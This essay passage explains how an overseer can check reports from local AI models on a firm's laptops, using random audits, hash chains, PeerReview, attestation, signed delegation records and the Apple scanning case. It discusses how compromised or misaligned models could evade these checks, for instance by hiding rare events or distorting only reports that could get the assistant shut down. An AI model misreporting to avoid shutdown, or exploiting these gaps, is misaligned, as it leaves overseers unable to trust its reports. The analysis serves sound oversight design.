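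Sun and colleagues scored their monitors with two judges from different model families, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max. In 40 of 48 comparisons, the judges agreed on whether the graph had helped. Using only one judge would have hidden the eight disagreements, but two judges that agree can still both be wrong.

### Honest, compromised and misaligned reporters

The best check depends on why the report is wrong.

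| Check | Honest local model | Compromised local model | Misaligned local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | finds common errors cheaply, but rarely finds rare ones | very unlikely to find a single hidden event | finds a habitual bias, but not a rare one |
| Planted events | measure recall on known harms | tell the firm little, since the attacker can report them and hide the real ones | fail if the model recognizes them |
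| Reading on demand | recovers details that the report left out | works only if the attacker can't alter the log or the software that copies it | works if software copies the passages |
| Source-linked report | prevents errors caused by rewording | works only if the attacker can't alter the log or the software that organizes it | removes the model's control over wording |
| Second channel | catches errors about actions that leave a record elsewhere | works unless the attacker controls both channels | works unless the model can influence both channels |

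Random audits are much more likely to catch an attacker who hides many events than one who hides few. With 1,000 audits a day across the firm, an attacker who hides 1,000 events in one day has about a 64% chance of being caught. The chance is about 31% for an attacker who hides one event every day for a year, and 0.1% for one who hides a single payroll transfer.

With the same effort, the overseer could read 1,000 events chosen at random from across the firm or all 100 events from each of ten laptops chosen at random. Any given event has the same chance of being read either way. Reading a whole laptop's log makes it easier to connect events that look harmless separately, such as an email with an approval and the transfer that follows it. But if an attacker hides ten events on one laptop, scattered audits have about a 1% chance of including at least one of them, while an audit of ten whole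 laptops has only a 0.1% chance.

A misaligned model that slightly understates the severity of most events is much easier to catch because the error is common. An overseer that compared 60 reports with their logs would probably notice the pattern. If the model distorts only the few reports that could get the assistant shut down, it is as hard to catch as an attacker who hides a few events.

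## What can be proved about a device without seeing its data?

Most checks on a local model require the overseer to read mail or files that were kept on the device for privacy. Cryptography can reduce this conflict by letting the device prove some facts about its data without sending it. For example, the device can prove that a log has not changed since a certain time, or that it is running a certain program. It is much harder to prove that the log was complete or that the report was true.

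### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

A *hash function* turns any text into a short number, called its *hash*. With a good hash function, it is practically impossible to find two texts with the same hash. In a *hash chain*, the hash of each log entry also depends on the hash before it:

new hash = H(previous hash, new entry)

A toy version shows how this works. Suppose each entry is a number, and H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the entry and keeps the last three digits. The payroll transfer with the forged approval might then produce this log:

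| Entry | As a number | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Email with the approval arrives | 417 | 417 |
| 2. Assistant opens the payroll file | 52 | 7 × 417 + 52 = 2,971, so 971 |
| 3. Assistant sends the file to the accountant | 903 | 7 × 971 + 903 = 7,700, so 700 |

The laptop signs the final hash, 700, with its private key and sends the signed hash to the overseer, while the log stays on the laptop. Suppose an attacker later replaces the odd letter in the sender's address, which changes the first entry from 417 to 416. The hashes become 416, 964 and 651. When the overseer asks for the log, the log's final hash no longer matches the signed 700. With this toy rule, the attacker could easily find another log that ends in 700, but a real hash function such as SHA-256 prevents that.

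Now suppose the compromised laptop never logs the transfer. The log has two entries, and the laptop signs 971, the correct hash for those entries, so every check succeeds. Numbering the entries wouldn't help, because the laptop assigns the numbers. A hash chain proves that the laptop hasn't altered the log after signing its hash, but the log may have been false or incomplete from the start.

The laptop can also rewrite anything it hasn't yet signed and sent, so the overseer should collect signed hashes often. Each hash is small, at 156 bytes in the system that *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes. If a laptop in the firm sent one for each of its 100 daily events, it would send about 16 kilobytes of hashes a day, compared with roughly 400 kilobytes for the log.

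Signed hashes also make random audits more private. In PeerReview's version of the chain, each step uses a hash of the entry's content instead of the content itself, so the laptop can send the full text of the one entry the overseer chose and only hashes for the other 99. The overseer can still recompute the whole chain. If the laptop signed the chain before the overseer chose, it can't alter the chosen entry unnoticed. The laptop should mix a random number into each entry before hashing it, or the overseer could guess a short, predictable entry and confirm the guess by hashing it.

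### Comparing logs and replaying them

PeerReview adds two checks to signed logs. It is designed for networks whose computers may belong to different owners, and it works as follows:

1. When one computer sends a message to another, both log it, and each gives the other a signed hash that covers the new entry.
2. Other computers, called *witnesses*, collect these signed hashes and regularly request the full log. If the log doesn't match the hashes, or the computer has kept different logs for different partners, its own signatures prove it.
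3. Each witness runs a trusted copy of the computer's software, gives it the inputs from the log and compares the outputs. A different output exposes the computer as faulty.

The first step catches some of the omissions that a hash chain misses. If the firm's mail server took part, it would hold the laptop's signed confirmation of the forged email, so the laptop couldn't later leave that email out of its log. But when an assistant opens a file on the laptop's own disk, no second computer is involved, so the laptop can still leave the event out.

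In one experiment, three faulty computers in a shared email system falsely replied that a stored object didn't exist. PeerReview exposed each one after its first false reply. Haeberlen and colleagues also prove that honest computers never expose another honest computer. But the checks take considerable resources. With five witnesses per computer, average network traffic in the email system rose from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. File servers with two witnesses each handled about a third as many requests, because each server also had to repeat the work of two others. When requests came in short bursts, postponing the checks until quiet periods avoided nearly all of this slowdown.

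Replay can't detect false inputs. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. A witness that replays the station's software with the false reading will get the same output, so it needs other evidence, such as a nearby station's reading or a satellite image.

Replay also reduces privacy, because the witnesses need the log. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend leaving out any part of a system that handles private text or encryption keys. In the email system, they checked only how computers stored and delivered encrypted data. The firm can't do the same, because its overseer needs to check what the local model wrote about private text.

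### Why replay is harder for language models

PeerReview requires software that always produces the same output from the same starting state and inputs. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, but the laptop can record the random seed so that a witness can repeat those choices. Even with the same seed, different chips and software may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. A tiny difference can occasionally change one token, and all the text after it may then differ too.

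The firm could require the same chips and software for the replay, or it could accept a replayed report that is only similar to the original. Accepting similar reports is risky because a report that omits the odd letter in an address is very similar to one that includes it.

Even a perfect replay would show only that the model writes this report when given this log. It would expose an attacker who had replaced the model or edited its output. But a misaligned model that played down an event would play it down again in the replay, and an honest model that made a mistake would repeat it. Haeberlen and colleagues similarly distinguish violating a protocol from violating its intent, and their system detects only the first.

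They also caution that accountability isn't enough when a fault does irreversible damage, such as a cash machine paying out money. The same applies once a payroll file has left the firm.

### Remote attestation

*Remote attestation* lets a device prove to another computer which software it is running. The device's chip contains a secret key installed at the factory. When the device starts a protected program, the hardware or its built-in software calculates a hash of that program, and the chip signs the hash with the key. The other computer verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved version.

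The firm could use this to check that every laptop runs the approved local model, and not one installed by an attacker, without reading any files. Haeberlen and colleagues point out that such systems need special hardware, a trusted operating system and an organization to certify both. The hash also describes the program only at startup, so it may not reveal a later attack on the running program.

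Attestation establishes little about whether a report is accurate. If the local model reads the forged approval and describes it as genuine, the laptop will still pass, because the approved software did write the report. It will also pass if planted text tells the model to report nothing unusual, or if the approved model has a learned bias. If all 10,000 laptops pass, they share the same blind spots, because they all run the same approved model.

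### Secure Minions checks the cloud, not the device

Attestation can also protect the device from the cloud. Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, describe Secure Minions, which lets someone use a large cloud model without letting the cloud provider read the messages:

1. The device and the cloud server agree on a secret key for the session.
2. The server uses attestation to prove that it runs the expected software on genuine chips in a protected mode. The protected area is called an *enclave*.
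3. The device encrypts its messages with the session key.
4. The server decrypts them only inside the enclave, runs the model there and encrypts the reply.

Biderman and colleagues assume that the device can be trusted and that no attacker can run code on it, but the firm doesn't know whether this is true. A compromised laptop could use Secure Minions to privately send the overseer a false report.

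The protection adds little time for large models. Attestation adds 2 to 6 seconds at the start of a chat. After that, a 32-billion-parameter model with inputs of about 8,000 tokens was less than 1% slower. A 3-billion-parameter model was about 28.5% slower in typical chat use, because encrypting data sent between the processors took a larger share of the total time. The prototype has had no security audit. It also ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud with closed-source Azure software, so in practice its users still have to trust Azure.

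Secure Minions could still make oversight easier, because the firm's staff might let an overseer read more if they knew what would happen to the data. For example, the enclave could run a program that reads a full email, sends out only a verdict and deletes everything else. Attestation would let each laptop verify the program before sending anything. The overseer could then receive the sender's full address without exposing it to the cloud provider or the firm's managers. But the laptop would still determine what the overseer receives.

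### Signing outputs and delegation paths

After an incident, investigators may need to know which agent made a statement and who gave it the task. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, propose two kinds of signed record for this. For the first, the software that runs the agent, rather than the model itself, signs a hash of everything the agent releases. For the second, the party that hands over a task and the party that accepts it both sign the same description of the handoff.

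In a simpler design, only the accepting party signs, so an attacker who steals its key can claim that anyone delegated the task. At the firm, a thief with one laptop's key could make it appear that the finance department's assistant had requested the payroll transfer. Requiring both signatures prevents this unless the attacker has both keys.

Liu and Yu measured the delay in a setup where one agent delegated a task to a second, which answered using a tool and a local Llama model. They ran 30 tasks with each design.

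| Evidence | Average time per task | Size of evidence | False delegation claim made with a stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 770.8 ms | none | impossible to check |
| Accepting party signs | 826.2 ms | 1,868 bytes | accepted |
| Both parties sign | 813.1 ms | 2,096 bytes | rejected |

Two signatures should take longer than one, but here they took less time, so differences of this size are partly noise. In a separate test on three Amazon cloud servers, issuing the evidence took 3.651 milliseconds on average and verifying it took 5.015. Those figures exclude some of the overhead of a real deployment, such as encrypted connections. At the same rate, verifying a million reports a day would take the firm about 84 minutes of computing, and the evidence would fill about 2 gigabytes. Having a frontier model read the logs would take much more computing.

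Liu and Yu point out that a signature doesn't show that an output is safe. A report with a valid signature can still be false, although the signature makes it harder for the sender to deny having released it. Their design also relies on the signing software working as intended, and an attacker who controls the laptop might replace that software.

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) combines signatures with an AI auditor. In its system, each agent does part of a task and passes the rest to the next. Every message carries its sender's signature and a hash of the message before it, so the final recipient has a record of the whole task. This added negligible delay compared with the time the models took. Software verifies the signatures, and then the model gpt-6.1-sol reads the record and names the malicious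 agent.

The system identified the right agent in 98% of attacks, including cases where it narrowed the blame to two agents. Laws and colleagues told the auditor that exactly one agent was an adversary and required it to name one even if none was obviously malicious, so the figure measures how well the system assigned blame after an attack, not how well it detected attacks. They report no false positive rate for teams without an attacker.

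In the attack most like a false report from a local model, an agent passed on a false intermediate result. The auditor identified the culprit in 83% of these cases, its lowest score. This may be because each agent knew facts that the others didn't, and the auditor couldn't look them up. Unlike verifying signatures, this part of the check also reduces privacy, because the auditor has to read the messages.

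### Apple's plan to search for abuse images on phones

Apple tried to build a system in which phones would report a specific kind of harm and reveal almost nothing else. In August 2021, it described a design for detecting known images of child sexual abuse among photos that people uploaded to iCloud Photos (Apple, 2021).

1. Child safety organizations supplied *perceptual hashes* of known abuse images. Unlike an ordinary hash, a perceptual hash stays the same when someone resizes or crops the image. Apple would use only hashes that at least two organizations, in countries with different governments, had submitted independently.
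2. The phone calculated a perceptual hash of each photo during upload and compared it with an encrypted copy of the list. Encryption hid the result even from the phone, which attached it to the photo in a sealed *safety voucher*.
3. Apple's servers could open vouchers only after an account exceeded a threshold, initially 30 matches. They could then open only the vouchers of matching photos, each of which contained a low-resolution copy. Phones also sent some fake vouchers, so that Apple couldn't count an account's matches before it reached the threshold.
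4. The server compared the low-resolution copies with the known images again, using a different perceptual hash. If they still matched, a person reviewed them, and confirmed cases went to a child safety organization.

Apple set the threshold to protect innocent people. When it tested 100 million ordinary photos, three matched by mistake. It cautiously assumed a much higher rate, one in a million. At that rate, if 100 million people each had 10,000 photos, about a million of them would have at least one false match. If false matches occur independently, the chance that any of the 100 million people would have 30 is practically zero.

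In this design, the phone didn't know which photos matched, so its software couldn't use the result to hide only the matches. A local model that doesn't know which events concern the overseer would likewise find it harder to hide only those events. But this works only if the phone runs unmodified software, because a modified phone could make vouchers from harmless photos instead.

The design would be much less useful for detecting most of the firm's harmful events. It compares images with a list of known ones, so it could help find known malicious attachments but not a newly forged approval. The threshold is also designed for offenders who have many illegal images, while a payroll thief may need only one transfer.

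### Objections to client-side scanning

*Client-side scanning* means searching people's data on their own devices and reporting what the search finds. Two months after Apple announced such a system, fourteen security researchers argued against client-side scanning in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They acknowledge Apple's engineering effort but conclude that the result was neither secure nor trustworthy.

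Abelson and colleagues are mainly concerned that governments could make the system search for other things. Adding pictures of a protest leader to the list would turn the system into a tool for finding dissidents. Apple's requirement that organizations in two countries supply each hash makes this harder, but they ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted the same list.

Apple planned to publish a hash of the complete list so that auditors could verify that the list contained only what the organizations had submitted. But possessing the original images is generally illegal, so auditors would have to trust the organizations about what the images showed. As with the three-entry log, a hash can prove that nobody has changed the list, but not that the list was right to begin with. Abelson and colleagues conclude that the secrecy such a system needs is incompatible with accountability.

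Apple answered that its human reviewers would notice if the matching photos didn't show abuse, and that it would refuse any request to report other material. This is a real safeguard, but cryptography can't enforce it, so it depends on Apple withstanding pressure from governments. Abelson and colleagues note that Apple had already moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to data centers under the control of a state-owned company.

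They also warn that attackers can study any scanner that runs on their own phones. Less than 48 hours after someone extracted Apple's hash function from a phone's software, people had made harmless images that matched other images' hashes. The second hash, which Apple would have kept secret on its server, was a sensible defense against such false matches, but it couldn't help with abuse images altered to avoid the first match, because the server couldn't have opened their vouchers. The phone would therefore have limited the whole system's recall, as the local model does in a cascade.

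### Apple's withdrawal and the debate in 2026

Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023). Its reasons became public in August 2023, after the child safety campaigner Sarah Gardner asked it to reconsider. She argued that the plan had protected privacy and could have removed millions of abuse images and videos from iCloud. Apple (2023) replied that it had found no practical way to scan without endangering its customers' security and privacy. It also asked how people could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool to look for political activity. Two years earlier, Apple had offered public hashes and outside audits to answer that question.

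In the same letter, Apple said it would continue to develop Communication Safety, which warns children about nude images. All the analysis takes place on the device, and Apple never receives the images. This avoids much of the conflict between privacy and oversight, but it also means Apple learns nothing about who sends such images.

In 2021, Abelson and colleagues expected a text scanner to rely on something like Europol's list of about 5,000 suspicious words, which would flag hunters and crime writers. Local models in 2026 can take context into account, so that objection is weaker. It still matters, though, because even one false alarm per thousand messages would produce millions of false alarms a day on a large messaging service.

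The objection that the search could be expanded is now stronger, because expanding Apple's search would have required adding specific images to a list, while a local language model may need only a new instruction. The 2026 proposals for signing agents' outputs don't resolve this, because a signature shows who released a report, not whether the search behind it was legitimate.

Abelson and colleagues distinguish scanners that protect the device's owner, such as antivirus software, from those that act against the owner. Chrome's scam detector protects the owner. The firm's monitoring is harder to classify. The firm owns the laptops and wants to prevent theft, but the model that checks for forged approvals could also check for employees who contact a union or a journalist.

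The firm can legally show its staff exactly what the local model looks for, so it has an option that Apple lacked. It could publish the model's instructions and include them in the software that attestation covers. Employees, or an auditor they trust, could then detect any change. But a dishonest employee could also read the instructions and learn what the model doesn't look for.
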